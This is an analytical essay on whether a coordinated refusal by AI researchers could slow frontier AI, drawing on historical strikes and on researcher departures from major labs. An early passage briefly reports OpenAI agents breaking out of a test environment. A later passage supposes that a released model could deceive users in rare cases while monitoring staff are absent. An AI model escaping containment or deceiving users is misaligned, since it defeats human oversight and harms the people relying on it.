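Suppose a refusal this winter has a 20% chance of drawing enough participants to delay the frontier by three months. The expected delay is 0.6 months. Suppose also that a year later, better agents have halved the possible delay to a month and a half. Waiting the year then increases the expected delay only if the chance of enough support more than doubles. If frightening incidents raise that chance to 50%, the expected delay is 0.75 months, but if it rises only to 30%, the expected delay falls to 0.45 months.

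Another alarming incident could persuade more researchers to join a refusal. The events of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, did a great deal to bring researchers together. A later delay might also be more useful to safety researchers, for the reasons given in the overhang argument. A failed refusal would do harm, because it would show managers how few people were prepared to stop. But nobody can control when an alarming incident happens, and one might come only after the labs no longer need most of their staff. The risk that researchers will lose their leverage is therefore a strong reason to organise early, by finding out who would join and on what terms, and a weaker reason to stop work before enough people are ready.

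Researchers could also refuse only the work of automating AI research. This would require fewer people to take part, and other researchers would keep their leverage longer. The labs still seem to need people for this work. Axios noted a report that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, was returning to OpenAI to do it. The July petition also focused on this work, asking for ways to pace automated AI development, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).

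But managers would fight this demand especially hard. Mowshowitz (2026) analyzes the documents for Anthropic's stock market listing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and concludes that self-improving AI is the company's core business plan and that it expects to lose to its rivals without it.

A refusal limited to staff working on automating AI research would also leave the lab's chips available for other capability work. In August 2026, OpenAI put extra security restrictions on its Astra models. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to training experiments with those models fell by 59%, but experiments with other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. If the automation staff stopped work, their colleagues could probably find uses for the idle chips just as quickly. The lab might take longer to build an automated researcher, but its other capability work would continue.

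### Whether a threat would speed up automation

Threatening to refuse could backfire, because a lab that fears a walkout has more reason to replace its researchers with AI. Employers have wanted to replace defiant workers with machines before. Jacobin's *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026) argues that the designers of the first computers had labour discipline in mind.

But the labs already have about as strong a motive to automate research as they could have. Pachocki writes that OpenAI is steering its research towards self-improving AI because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier. He says OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics with more attention, but that self-improvement and automated alignment research are more urgent. Because OpenAI has already put automation ahead of other research, it has little effort left to add, and a threat of refusal would probably not bring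 its automated researcher forward by much.

The threat of a refusal might instead change how managers use the agents they already have. They could require researchers to write down the reasons for their decisions, train agents on those records, and make sure that no important project depends on a few people who might leave. These steps are cheap and would take weeks or months. They would most reduce the leverage of planners, whose judgement is the hardest thing for a lab to copy. Organisers who announce a refusal long before they can carry it out would give managers time to take these precautions.

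Relying on AI agents during a walkout would also create a risk for the lab. Pachocki believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he expects progress to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring. A lab that replaced its absent researchers with agents would have fewer people to monitor more AI activity. Careful managers would slow down, giving the researchers some of the delay they wanted, but if managers recklessly carried on, the refusal would have made the lab more dangerous.

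## How employers coped when scarce skilled workers went on strike

Employers found ways to keep operating through strikes by skilled staff long before they had AI agents. For a refusal meant to slow AI, how much work went undone in those strikes, and for how long, matters at least as much as who won, which is what histories usually concentrate on. Strikers can lose a dispute and still cause a long delay, as American air traffic controllers did in 1981.

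### The air traffic controllers' strike of 1981

On 3 August 1981, members of the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO) went on strike against their employer, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), over pay and hours. About 11,400 of the 17,272 people in the controller workforce joined, or 66%, according to *Air Traffic Control System*, the National Transportation Safety Board's summary of its investigation. The country had 14,000 commercial flights a day, carrying 800,000 passengers, and PATCO expected that grounding them would strengthen its position, according to *More Than a Labor Dispute*, a history of the strike.

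Federal law barred the controllers from striking, and President Reagan warned that he would fire anyone who did not return promptly. On 5 August he fired those still out, who numbered 11,345 according to h2g2's *The 1981 US Air Traffic Controllers Strike*. According to Time's *The Skies Grow Friendlier*, he insisted there was no strike, because the controllers had quit.

Under the FAA's contingency plan, about 3,000 supervisors went back to directing aircraft alongside the controllers who had stayed (early counts ranged from 2,000 to 5,000), and the armed forces supplied 500 controllers at first and later 900. About half of scheduled flights took off in the first two days. At the end of the first week, the FAA told the 22 largest airports to cut their schedules to 50% for at least a month, as Time's *Turbulence in the Tower* reported. When NTSB investigators examined the system in August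 and September, it had recovered enough to carry 75% to 83% of the airline traffic scheduled before the strike.

The FAA lost two thirds of its controllers, but after the first weeks its capacity was down by no more than about a quarter. Supervisors and soldiers filled in for some of the missing controllers, and the remaining staff were ready to work 60-hour weeks. The FAA also had some slack. Before the strike, it believed that it employed more controllers than it needed.

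The FAA found recruits easily, with 1,763 people applying in the first five hours in New York City alone, but training them took years, according to *Conditions Within the Air Traffic Control Work Force at Six FAA Facilities* (McLure, 1986), testimony to Congress from its auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO). The FAA had 13,200 fully qualified controllers just before the strike, about 3,400 just after it, and still only 8,300 in September 1985. Qualifying used to take four to five years. The government roughly halved that by waiving rules on how long trainees had to spend in each grade, but only 58% of recruits passed the FAA's academy. Managers at the New York Center, one of the worst-hit facilities, estimated that 59% of the academy graduates they received failed or withdrew. At those rates, fewer than one recruit in four would have qualified there.

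The government won. The strikers lost their jobs, and their union did not survive. But the FAA did not lift the last of its special limits on traffic until December 1983, 28 months after the walkout. The limits initially cut traffic by about 20%. If they eased at a steady rate, the country lost nearly three months' worth of flights. Researchers who wanted only to slow AI might regard a similar result as a success, although the disruption depended on the controllers never returning to work.

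The FAA could tolerate being short of staff for so long partly because the losses fell on others. Airlines lost ticket sales, passengers lost flights, and no rival agency could take over American airspace in the meantime. A frontier lab that ran at three quarters of its normal pace for two years would lose customers to competitors.

### The Boeing engineers' strike of 2000

Engineers and technicians at Boeing won much more with a much shorter strike, which began on 9 February 2000 and lasted 40 days. The company counted 15,000 strikers and the union 17,000, in a Seattle-area bargaining unit of 20,224. The strikers wanted guaranteed raises and bonuses like those Boeing had given its machinists, and many felt that managers no longer respected engineering.

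Much of the Boeing strikers' leverage came from a few hundred engineers whom the FAA had authorised as designated engineering representatives. They had to approve every aspect of an aircraft before Boeing could deliver it, and a single plane might need more than 50 of their signatures. *Prideless In Seattle* (Braham, 2000) reports the union's claim that 392 of the 416 representatives in the Seattle area had joined the strike, making up about 2% of the strikers. An insider told Braham that Boeing could use managers to "buck rivets" but not to sign the FAA's paperwork.

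Boeing delivered 75 aircraft in the first quarter instead of the 125 it had planned, according to Boeing (2000). The company put the lost sales at $2.6 billion, FlightGlobal reported. In March it declared an impasse and imposed its first offer, which 99% of the union's members had rejected, on anyone who was working. An engineer recalls in AVweb's *The Boeing Strike* that this hardened the strikers' resolve, although some drifted back to work. The union had no strike fund, so Boeing might have won by waiting. But leaders of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, told the company they would support the strikers for as long as it took. Soon afterwards Boeing dropped its proposed benefit cuts, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *White-collar Boeing strike sends message* (2000).

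The Boeing settlement guaranteed raises of at least 3% a year and bonuses of up to $2,500, and employees did not have to start paying health insurance premiums. According to CBS News' *Boeing Engineers Return To Work*, more than 70% of those voting approved it, although it lacked the 10% bonus that the machinists had received.

However, the strike had almost no lasting effect on production. Boeing delivered 489 commercial jets in 2000 (Boeing, 2001), against a plan of about 490. It presumably had room to catch up because it had planned fewer deliveries than in 1999, a record year. Once the engineers returned, it could also quickly deliver aircraft that had been waiting only for signatures.

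Staff at a frontier lab could try something similar by refusing to approve a model for release. That would delay the release, but research could continue, and the lab could catch up as soon as approvals resumed. The refusal would also be easier to get around, because the FAA decided who could sign for an aircraft, while a lab can usually choose who approves a model unless a regulator requires particular people to do it.

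The deeper conflict at Boeing continued after the engineers won their contract. KNKX's *Did the Boeing engineers' strike of 2000 succeed in the long run?* describes talented people resigning after the return to work, and tension between strikers, managers and colleagues who had crossed the picket line. Surveys found that trust had improved by 2006. Boeing also outsourced much of the design of its next airliner, the 787. KNKX's account doesn't show that the strike caused this, but outsourcing can make an employer less dependent on people who have walked out before.

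### Samsung's automated factories

Chip factories more closely resemble a lab that has automated much of its work. Samsung Electronics, the world's largest maker of memory chips, faced its first full-scale walkout in July 2024. About 6,540 union members, out of roughly 120,000 staff in South Korea, had said they would join an initial three-day strike, according to ABC News' *Samsung Electronics workers announce 'indefinite' strike*. The union extended the strike, but members returned to work after 25 days without a deal because of the cost to them. The company had reported no disruption to production, according to Jin's *Samsung Electronics employees to resume work after 25-day walkout*.

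Far more Samsung workers took part in 2026. Profits from the AI boom had soared, and workers wanted a share like the one staff at its rival SK Hynix received. On 23 April, more than 40,000 reportedly joined a one-day protest, and many skipped that night's shift. The union said output fell by 18% for memory chips and by 58% at Samsung's foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. Samsung declined to comment on these figures, according to *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says* (Jin, 2026).

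The Asia Business Daily's *Memory Line Production Output Drops by 18%* attributes the difference to the kind of work. Memory lines make a few standard products in huge numbers and run largely by themselves once they are stable. A foundry makes dozens or hundreds of products at once, so skilled workers have to step in at many points. AI research is more like foundry work, since a lab runs many different experiments and changes its plans as results come in. Serving a finished model to customers is more standardised, like making memory.

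An eight-hour shift is too short to show how well automation would hold up over weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that the union had planned an 18-day strike from 21 May, which Samsung believed could shut down production completely. Because automated lines take time to restart, production might have needed another two to three weeks to return to normal, roughly doubling the length of the disruption, according to All About Industries' *Dispute Over Bonus Payments Leads to General Strike at Samsung*. AI agents at a lab might similarly manage for a few days on their existing instructions and then do much worse as those ran out, although they should be far easier to restart than a chip factory.

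Samsung and its union averted a planned 18-day strike by reaching a deal hours before the deadline. The union had claimed the strike would cost Samsung more than 1 trillion won (about $676 million) a day, and South Korea's prime minister had warned of up to 100 trillion won in damage to the economy. The government threatened to use emergency powers to force a settlement, and a court ordered the union to keep enough staff at work to protect equipment and materials, according to Newsday (2026). According to *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal* (Sobhan, 2026), the deal made about 78,000 employees eligible for bonuses of roughly $370,000 each, and nearly 74% of the union members who voted approved it.

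The workers' unity did not last. At an October hearing, a lawmaker complained that staff who make phones and appliances had received a settlement payment of only 6 million won, or about $4,000 (권, 2026, *최승호 삼성 노조위원장 "파업 전제로 교섭 진행했던 건 아냐"*). By early June, the largest union had reportedly lost so many members that it no longer represented a majority of the workforce (Fan, 2026, *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks*). On 1 December, the two main unions, with 53,595 and 31,235 members, sent the company separate demands for next year's talks and disagreed over whether to bargain together (박, 2026, *삼성전자 양대 노조, 0시 나란히 교섭 요구…2027년 임단협 시동*).

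### Hidden damage to quality

Output figures can miss some of the harm from a strike, because work done during a dispute may be worse in ways that nobody notices at first. *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations* (Krueger and Mas, 2002) examines a long strike in the mid-1990s at a Bridgestone/Firestone tyre factory in Decatur, Illinois. The company hired replacement workers and ran the factory 24 hours a day on 12-hour shifts. Some years later, many tyres from Decatur turned out to have treads that could separate on the road.

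The two economists compared tyres made at Decatur before, during and after the dispute, and also compared Decatur with factories that had no strike. Tyres made at Decatur during the dispute were about 15 times more likely to lead to a financial claim. They also did worse in Firestone's engineering tests than tyres made there afterwards or at other factories. *Econ-Atrocity*, a summary of the study, reports an estimate that defective tyres made during the dispute caused at least 40 deaths.

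Krueger and Mas found that defects were especially common in early 1994, when Firestone demanded wage concessions, and again in late 1995 and early 1996, when many replacements worked alongside permanent staff. Replacements' lack of training does not explain this timing very well. Bad labor relations seem to have done much of the harm, affecting even the work of people who knew the job well.

Studies of other industries found similar results. Alexandre Mas later found that construction machines Caterpillar made during its labour disputes of the 1990s resold for less than comparable machines. Jonathan Gruber and Morris Kleiner found that patients admitted to New York hospitals during nurses' strikes were more likely to die than patients admitted to the same hospitals at other times.

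Air traffic control was a partial exception. The NTSB concluded the FAA had kept the system running without compromising its basic procedures. The FAA protected safety by cutting the number of flights, whereas Firestone tried to keep up production. But in a later GAO survey of five facilities serving northern New Jersey, 65% of supervisors said the lack of fully qualified controllers was making it harder to maintain safety, although most staff rated safety overall as adequate or better.

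At a frontier lab, some losses of quality would be obvious. If a new model were worse at programming than the old one, the lab would see it in its test scores and probably hold the model back until someone fixed it, which would add to the delay the researchers wanted. But the lab might release a model on time that programmed well and deceived its users in rare situations, because that fault would be much harder to catch, especially if the people who knew how to look for it had left.

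Such a fault would also be in every copy of the model, not just one batch as with tyres, so millions of people could be using a defective model within a day. But a lab can withdraw a model from its own service far faster than a manufacturer can recall tyres, if it notices the problem and has not released the model for others to download.

Whether a refusal made models more dangerous would depend largely on whether managers behaved like the FAA or like Firestone, and competition pushes them towards Firestone's choice. The Decatur figures also suggest that the return to work could be risky. A team could miss a serious mistake if those who had left and those who had stayed no longer trusted one another enough to share their doubts, even though researchers who had refused over safety concerns would presumably not become careless the way embittered factory workers might.

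### What gave strikers leverage, and how much of it AI researchers have

Across these strikes, the share of staff who stopped work was a poor guide to how much output the employer lost.

| Strike | Staff who stopped work | Output lost |
|---|---|---|
| US air traffic controllers, August and September 1981 | 66% | 17% to 25% of scheduled airline capacity |
| Boeing engineers and technicians, first quarter of 2000 | 74% to 84% of the Seattle-area unit, for 40 days | 40% of planned deliveries, made up by December |
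| Samsung, July 2024 | About 5% of staff in South Korea | None, according to the company |
| Samsung memory lines, one night in April 2026 | Unknown | 18% |
| Samsung foundry lines, the same night | Unknown | 58% |

The FAA coped better than Boeing largely because it could call on thousands of supervisors and soldiers who already knew the job. Many managers at frontier labs were once researchers, and a large company such as Google can also move engineers across from other divisions. These people could probably keep one important project going if the lab dropped the rest, much as the FAA gave priority to some flights over others. But training methods have changed so much that a manager who last ran a training effort three years ago has more to relearn than a supervisor returning to a radar screen. The armed forces also have no similar reserve of people who can train frontier models.

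New recruits would be of little use at first. Although the FAA had plenty of applicants, it was still well short of its old number of qualified controllers four years after the strike. Labs have trained newcomers much faster, but usually with experienced colleagues to teach them.

Inventory can also help an employer hold out during a strike. A manufacturer can sell from its warehouse, and a lab's nearest equivalent is a finished but unreleased model, such as Anthropic had in April 2026. Releasing it after the researchers walked out could reassure customers and investors for months. The refusal would then affect a later model, so outsiders might wrongly conclude that the refusal had failed. AI agents would also help the lab, especially with work as predictable as running a memory-chip production line.

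Governments helped employers in several of these disputes. Reagan fired the controllers, and the South Korean government and courts restricted what Samsung's workers could do. After the settlement, South Korea's labour ministry issued guidance that bonuses tied to a fixed share of profits could not be the subject of a labour dispute. At Samsung Biologics, a drug manufacturer in the same group, about 400 workers began a three-week partial strike on 6 November 2026. *Samsung Biologics labor dispute drags on as union stages another strike* (Nam, 2026) reports that a court ruling required the most important production to continue at normal levels. In December 2010, Spain's government went further and put air traffic controllers under military law to get them back to work.

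The US government could well side with the labs, because its Treasury secretary has rejected an American pause. It might press for minimum staffing on services that hospitals or the armed forces rely on. Forcing people to do research would be much harder, because a court can check whether an air traffic controller is at the radar screen but has no good way to tell whether a researcher is trying to think of a better training method.

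How long strikers could hold out depended on solidarity. Boeing's engineers had powerful allies and stayed on strike for 40 days without a strike fund. At Samsung, a strike by about 5% of the Korean workforce achieved nothing in 2024. Two years later, the threat of a far larger walkout won huge bonuses, but they were shared unequally, which split the workforce. A lab could try to divide its researchers in the same way, by offering enormous sums to the few whose work it most needed. Some would refuse because they object to the work itself, but the lab would only have to persuade enough of them to keep its main project going.

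People who stay may also resist having the strikers back. In a 1986 GAO survey, more than 60% of controllers, supervisors and support staff, and 85% of managers at the largest facilities, opposed rehiring even some of the strikers Reagan had fired. Researchers who planned to return after six months would need to agree on terms before they left, because their colleagues might oppose their return.

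The biggest difference between AI researchers and the strikers who won concessions is how quickly the employer loses money. Scarcity matters less here than one might expect. Boeing's production workers, whose jobs managers could partly fill, struck for more than seven weeks in 2024 and won a 38% raise over four years. AVweb's *Boeing Strike Over* puts the cost to the company at more than $10 billion. The workers had leverage because aircraft stopped leaving the factory. Stopping research would not interrupt a daily delivery in this way, although stopping service to customers would.

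Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab earns $100 million a day. If the engineers who run its services walk out and a tenth of customers' requests fail, the lab loses $10 million a day from the start. If its researchers walk out instead, the next model might be two months late and cost the lab a fifth of its revenue for those two months, or $1.2 billion. But if the model was due in six months, the lab loses none of that money until then. Managers who look ahead will take the loss seriously from the beginning, and so may investors, but managers can still wait several months to see whether the researchers lose their resolve or run out of savings before the losses begin.

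Researchers could put more pressure on the lab by persuading the staff who run its services to join them. But that would bring in people who may care less about the pace of AI, and it would make government intervention more likely. It could also free chips that normally serve customers, which the lab could use for experiments if enough researchers kept working to run them.

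## What happened to AI labs that lost groups of researchers

No frontier lab has yet faced a coordinated refusal, but researchers often leave these labs, sometimes in groups. If a lab's models stop improving after a group leaves, a refusal would probably hurt the lab too. Most of the people who left went straight to a competitor, though, so their departures are better evidence of how much a refusal would harm one lab than of how much it would delay frontier development.

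The most useful measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Since September 2024 the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year, so one point represents about 26 days of frontier progress. Most scores could be off by two or three points in either direction, which is equivalent to roughly two months of progress. The last column of the table shows how much earlier another lab's model had reached the same score.

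| Model | Released | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 0 (a record) |
| OpenAI, o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 0 (a record) |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 0 (a record) |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | 1 |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 133.0 | 7 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | April 2026 | 152.6 | 5 |
| xAI, Grok 4 | July 2025 | 146.9 | 3 |
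| xAI, Grok 4.20 | February 2026 | 152.1 | 3 |
| xAI, Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 156.2 | 6 |
| Thinking Machines, Inkling-Small | July 2026 | 150.2 | 9 |

### The group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI announced the departure of Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research (OpenAI, 2020). It expected him and a handful of colleagues to start a project focused less on products and more on research, according to the forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*. Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of GPT-3, also left around then, as did Sam McCandlish, who had worked on scaling laws (formulas that predict how much a model improves with more data and compute). So did Chris Olah, who studied the inner workings of models, and Jack Clark, who ran policy. The Financial Times, as quoted in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*, attributed the split to disagreements over OpenAI's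 direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Eleven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and raised $124 million (Moss, 2021, *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*).

After OpenAI lost much of the team behind its best model, it released InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that was better at following instructions, in January 2022. It released GPT-3.5 that March, ChatGPT that November, and GPT-4 in March 2023.

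METR has estimated the length of task that each model could complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Unlike Epoch AI's index, these estimates cover GPT-3. In the figures that Epoch AI reproduces, the length was about two seconds for GPT-2, nine seconds for GPT-3 and a little over five minutes for GPT-4. It doubled about every eight months between GPT-2's announcement in February 2019 and GPT-3, and about every six and a half months between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The GPT-2 estimate is very rough, but these estimates show no sign of a slowdown.

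The release dates don't show whether the split slowed OpenAI. GPT-3 came 15 months after GPT-2, and GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3. The second wait might have been shorter if Brown and the others had stayed. But GPT-4 used nearly 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3, and OpenAI would have needed time to buy and connect that many chips whoever was on the staff.

### OpenAI's losses in 2024

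Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike left within hours of each other in May 2024 (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*). Together they had led a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. By August, nearly half the staff who worked on the long-term risks of AI had left, a former colleague, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). John Schulman, a co-founder, left for Anthropic that month, after which three of OpenAI's 11 founders remained (Fortune, 2024). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, resigned in September.

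OpenAI's models improved much faster after Sutskever left. The company's best score rose by less than three points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, which came out the week he left, and by 18 points in the next 11 months. OpenAI made ten of the 13 models that set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026.

The departures didn't cause this. OpenAI had learned to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and other labs' scores soon jumped as well. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, four months after Sutskever left, so he and others who had already left probably deserve some credit for it. That explanation is weaker for the models of 2025 and 2026. Jerry Tworek, who led the development of o1, has since left too, according to Intelligibberish's online article *Karpathy Joins Anthropic*, which lists at least 21 leaders who have left OpenAI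 since 2024.

OpenAI could absorb these losses partly because it had successors ready, such as Jakub Pachocki, who already knew the work when he took over as chief scientist. It also grew its staff almost sixfold after late 2023, not counting this year's expansion, and bought far more compute. The loss of the safety staff is weak evidence of how departures affect capability work, though a lab with fewer people urging caution might release models sooner.

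### Google and the authors of the transformer

In 2017 eight Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models. All eight had left by 2023, most to found or join start-ups. Google was then well behind OpenAI for much of 2023. Its PaLM 2 model scored about 115 that May, 11 points below GPT-4.

At least part of Google's trouble came from its reluctance to release what it had, rather than from losing researchers. Noam Shazeer, one of the eight Transformer researchers, left in 2021 because he was unhappy with Google's slow approvals and had failed to get permission to launch a chatbot called Meena, according to Huxiu's *谷歌Transformer之父跳槽OpenAI，沙泽尔究竟在想什么？* (2026). Google's PaLM, which it trained but did not release, scored about 115 in April 2022, against about 119 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Both estimates are so uncertain that the two models may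 have been equally good.

Google rehired Shazeer in 2024 through a $2.7 billion licensing deal with his start-up, Character.AI, and made him co-lead of its Gemini models. In March 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro set a record on the index. Huxiu credits Shazeer with helping Gemini catch up with ChatGPT on many tests. But Google's scores had already risen by ten points between December 2023 and May 2024, before he returned, and it had merged its two main AI research groups in 2023. The price reflects how much Google's executives valued him, but it also covered a licence to the start-up's technology.

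In June 2026 Shazeer left again, this time for OpenAI, where he leads research on model architecture. *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026) reported that Sam Altman said he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI began. This move is too recent to be a useful test, because any model Google released in the following few months would rely a good deal on work done while he was there.

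### Meta's rebuilding and xAI's lost founders

Meta's Llama 3.1 came within about a point of the record in July 2024, but nine months later Llama 4 was more than 11 points behind. Meta had been losing researchers since at least 2023, when two who had worked on Llama co-founded the French company Mistral. In mid-2025, Fortune compared retention at four labs using data from the venture capital firm SignalFire, and Meta's was the worst. Meta had kept 64% of the people it hired over the previous two years, OpenAI 67%, DeepMind 78% and Anthropic 80%. But OpenAI set most of the records with a retention rate almost as low as Meta's, so turnover alone cannot explain why Llama 4 fell so far behind.

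Meta's response is more informative. From June 2025 it offered very large pay packages to researchers at rival labs and built a new group under Alexandr Wang. The group's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had been one of the main developers of ChatGPT and GPT-4 at OpenAI. Axios reported that several recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. The index lists no new Meta model for a year after Llama 4. Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored about six points below the record, roughly half the previous gap. Even with a very large budget, Meta took about ten months to rebuild its research group and release a competitive model, and it was still several months behind.

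The losses went further at xAI, which Elon Musk started in 2023 with 11 co-founders. All 11 had reportedly left by late March 2026, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). They included the chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, and the heads of pretraining and reasoning, Manuel Kroiss and Tony Wu. Six left in February and March 2026. The co-founders left behind one of the world's largest training clusters, with more than 200,000 Nvidia chips.

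xAI was already losing ground when the founders left, so their departures may not explain why the table shows it going from three months behind in February to six months behind in August. It gained about 0.7 points a month between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, before most of those six departures, and about 0.7 a month from then until Grok 4.6. The record rose by more than a point a month throughout.

Poor results may also have caused some of the departures. Jimmy Ba, another co-founder, reportedly resigned amid tension over demands for better models. In March Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations (Fortune, 2026). When researchers leave a lab that is already struggling, it is hard to tell how much their leaving contributed to its later weakness.

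The later figures also reflect Musk's attempts to recover. SpaceX bought xAI in February and in August completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. Around then, Musk reportedly told Cursor's staff at a meeting that xAI had fallen behind (Pearl, 2026, *Not ‘Used to Losing’*). In November the company laid off about 60 people who worked on its image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

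SpaceX also rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). A weakened lab can therefore speed up its competitors by renting them compute it cannot use well. This is a risk for organisers of a refusal, because a lab whose researchers had walked out would have the same reason to rent out idle chips.

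### Moving to a rival, or leaving the field

In nearly all these cases, the researchers continued similar work elsewhere. Suppose two labs have equal staff and compute, and their output follows the Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights. If a fifth of lab A's research labour moves to lab B, A's output falls to 89% of normal and B's rises to 110%, so their combined output falls by only 0.5%. If the same people stop working on AI altogether, combined output falls by about 5%. If B was already in the lead, moving there speeds up frontier development.

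Researchers now move between labs constantly. Fortune reported that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1. Anthropic has since hired John Jumper from Google DeepMind, who won a Nobel prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, so it is hard to guess how much he will affect language models. Schulman stayed at Anthropic for only about six months before joining Murati's start-up, which was also hiring from OpenAI, Character.AI and DeepMind, according to Fortune (2025).

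Far fewer people leave AI development altogether, and most of them did not do capability work. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026) describes several, drawing partly on interviews in New York Magazine. Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI. Miles Brundage led policy research there and now runs an organisation that audits AI companies. David Robinson was responsible for the safety reports on 12 of OpenAI's model releases. Jacob Coxon is the exception. He worked on making models more able and autonomous, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, and quit in September 2026. Losing one capability researcher has too small an effect to show up in a lab's results, so these resignations may matter more as public warnings.

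Some new ventures come closer to removing labour from the frontier, because their founders left a leading lab and then released little. Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Epoch AI's scores up to August 2026 include no model from it. The company said from the start that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so it may have made progress that outsiders cannot see. Its chief executive has also left for Meta. The first two models from Murati's company, Thinking Machines, appeared in those scores in July 2026, about 17 months after Schulman joined. The better one was roughly nine months behind the frontier. By then the company was also losing co-founders. Lilian Weng, who left for health reasons and then reportedly rejoined OpenAI, was the fourth to go within a year.

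OpenAI lost Sutskever, Murati and a number of their colleagues, and for a year or two no other lab near the frontier gained most of their skills. This is about the closest known case to a refusal by senior researchers, and it supports those who doubt that a refusal would slow development, since OpenAI kept setting records. But these people left over many months, and colleagues who knew their work stayed.

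### Did the founding of Anthropic speed up the race?

Anthropic is the most important example of researchers leaving a lab over its direction and starting another. Its critics argue that this sped up the AI race. The founders took what they had learned from GPT-3 to a second company, which then needed competitive products to pay for its compute. Another strong lab also gave OpenAI and Google more reason to hurry. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Since then, the median top-ranked model has kept the lead for only about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

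One can estimate Anthropic's direct effect by deleting its models from the index and seeing when another company reached the same scores. Another company matched Claude 3 Opus after six weeks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 12, though Claude 3 Opus led GPT-4 by only 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. Anthropic set no records from September 2024 until June 2026, so deleting its models changes nothing for that period. Claude Fable 5 then took the lead, and no other company had matched its score nine weeks later, when the data end. On this measure, Anthropic advanced the frontier by weeks or a few months at a time.

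This estimate could be too low because it leaves out the pressure Anthropic put on competitors, which might otherwise have released their models later. It could also be too high because, without the split, Brown, McCandlish and the others might have stayed at OpenAI and improved its models sooner.

Anthropic's defenders reply that the company raised safety standards. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and held it back for about a year, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT and set off the commercial boom. In September 2023 it published a policy that requires stronger safeguards for developing more dangerous models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within eight months. Anthropic also gives people who worry about AI a say in how a leading model behaves. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, for example, Carlsmith describes taking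 a job there to help design Claude's character.

Kokotajlo calls the weakness in this defence a "moral debt". He told New York Magazine that the labs gain power by building a technology they consider dangerous and promise to use that power well later. They can delay keeping that promise for as long as a competitor is still developing the technology. Jeff Wu, who worked at both companies, said that Anthropic relies on a story that its competitors are irresponsible, so it has to keep racing.

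The founding of Anthropic probably sped up capability work somewhat, and more in 2026 than in its early years. Whether better safety practice has made up for that depends on how well safety policies work when a lab has to give up something valuable to keep them, which has rarely been tested. Researchers who leave because they think their employer is reckless may come to believe that the world needs a more careful frontier lab, and investors will readily fund one. A pledge to stop capability work would therefore have to explicitly rule out building a new frontier lab.

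### From scattered departures to a joint refusal

All of these labs kept improving after they lost researchers, which is good evidence that a few famous researchers cannot halt a lab by resigning. It is much weaker evidence about a large refusal, partly because the index is too imprecise to detect the delays a refusal might cause. By the earlier estimate, if 30% of a lab's research labour stopped for six months, its next model might be delayed by only two weeks. Two weeks of progress is half a point on the index, and the uncertainty in a single score is several times as large. The 2024 departures could have delayed OpenAI by a month without a visible effect in the table.

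The labs could also recover by promoting people who already knew the work, as OpenAI did with Pachocki, and by hiring from one another, as Meta did on a huge scale. Even xAI, which lost all its founders, could recruit from competitors whose staff were still working. A joint refusal by the training leads at every leading lab would largely remove both options.

Meta's ten months are the best available guide to how long rebuilding might take, but a lab recovering from a refusal could be faster or slower. It would still have its recent methods, code and half-finished models, whereas Meta was replacing an approach that had failed. That should speed up recovery, as should AI agents, which are now far more useful than they were in mid-2025. However, Meta filled its new group with people who had just built the best models in the world, and during a joint refusal those people would be refusing to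 work.

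## Whether other Western companies would take up refused work

If researchers at all the leading labs refused together, those labs could not replace them by hiring from one another, but a company whose researchers had not joined could continue the work. Companies have already taken up work that an AI developer refused, most clearly in two disputes with the US military.

### Project Maven after Google

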